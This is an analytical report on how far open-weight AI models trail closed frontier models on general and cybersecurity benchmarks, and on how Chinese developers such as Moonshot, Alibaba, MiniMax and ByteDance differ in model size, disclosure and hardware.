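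When version 5 of the index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and K3.1 Pro had 46. The gap between them grew to 12 points, from 3 on the previous version. The models had not changed, so the difference comes from the new tests, which are more often private and include more agentic work.

Researchers often convert such gaps into time by finding the earliest closed model that reached an open model's score and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses this method to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates from Artificial Analysis scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

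The lag is longer in cybersecurity. On 16 October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model in that field, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. An earlier study by the British government's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

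The difference between three months and six or seven has at least two causes. Raschka and Epoch AI judged different models, because K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, after Epoch AI's October study. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months on its own index of general ability between January and May 2026, so a stricter method alone does not explain its cybersecurity figure. Chinese developers have put much of their effort into coding and office work, which customers pay for, and may have trained less for hacking.

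Private tests are a weaker explanation. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests and by 4 to 6 months on public ones, which suggests that developers tune their models to public tests. But most of the tests in the index behind Raschka's figure are also private, and the lag there was only three months.

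An open model can be harmful even if it lags by half a year. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Similarities and differences between the companies

Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax have all built mixture-of-experts models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Each company's largest model uses between 2.4 and 4.0 per cent of its parameters on each token. This share has mostly fallen in newer models. It dropped from 5.5 per cent in DeepSeek-V3 to 3.1 per cent in V4-Pro and more than halved between MiniMax M3 and M4, though it rose slightly between Kimi K2 and K3.

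The companies also advertise the total parameter count. MiniMax gives M4's 2.74 trillion parameters at the start of its description, Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro "3T-class", and Alibaba put 10 trillion in a subheading about models it has yet to train. The total is convenient for publicity because it is large, easy to compare, and more impressive than a figure such as Qwen3.8-Max's 34 points.

The companies differ more in what they let outsiders check. Moonshot and Alibaba have released weights, but MiniMax has not yet released M4's, so Artificial Analysis lists M4 as proprietary. ByteDance has not even confirmed the size of its planned model.

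Their hardware differs too. Caixin reported that MiniMax adapted M4 to run on Chinese chips while investors were worried about a shortage of computing power, and Alibaba is training its next model on chips from its own subsidiary. ByteDance has not disclosed which chips it is using for its large model. ByteDance is the only one of the four companies known to forbid distilling competitors' models, so its model's scores would be easier to attribute to the model's own size, data and training.
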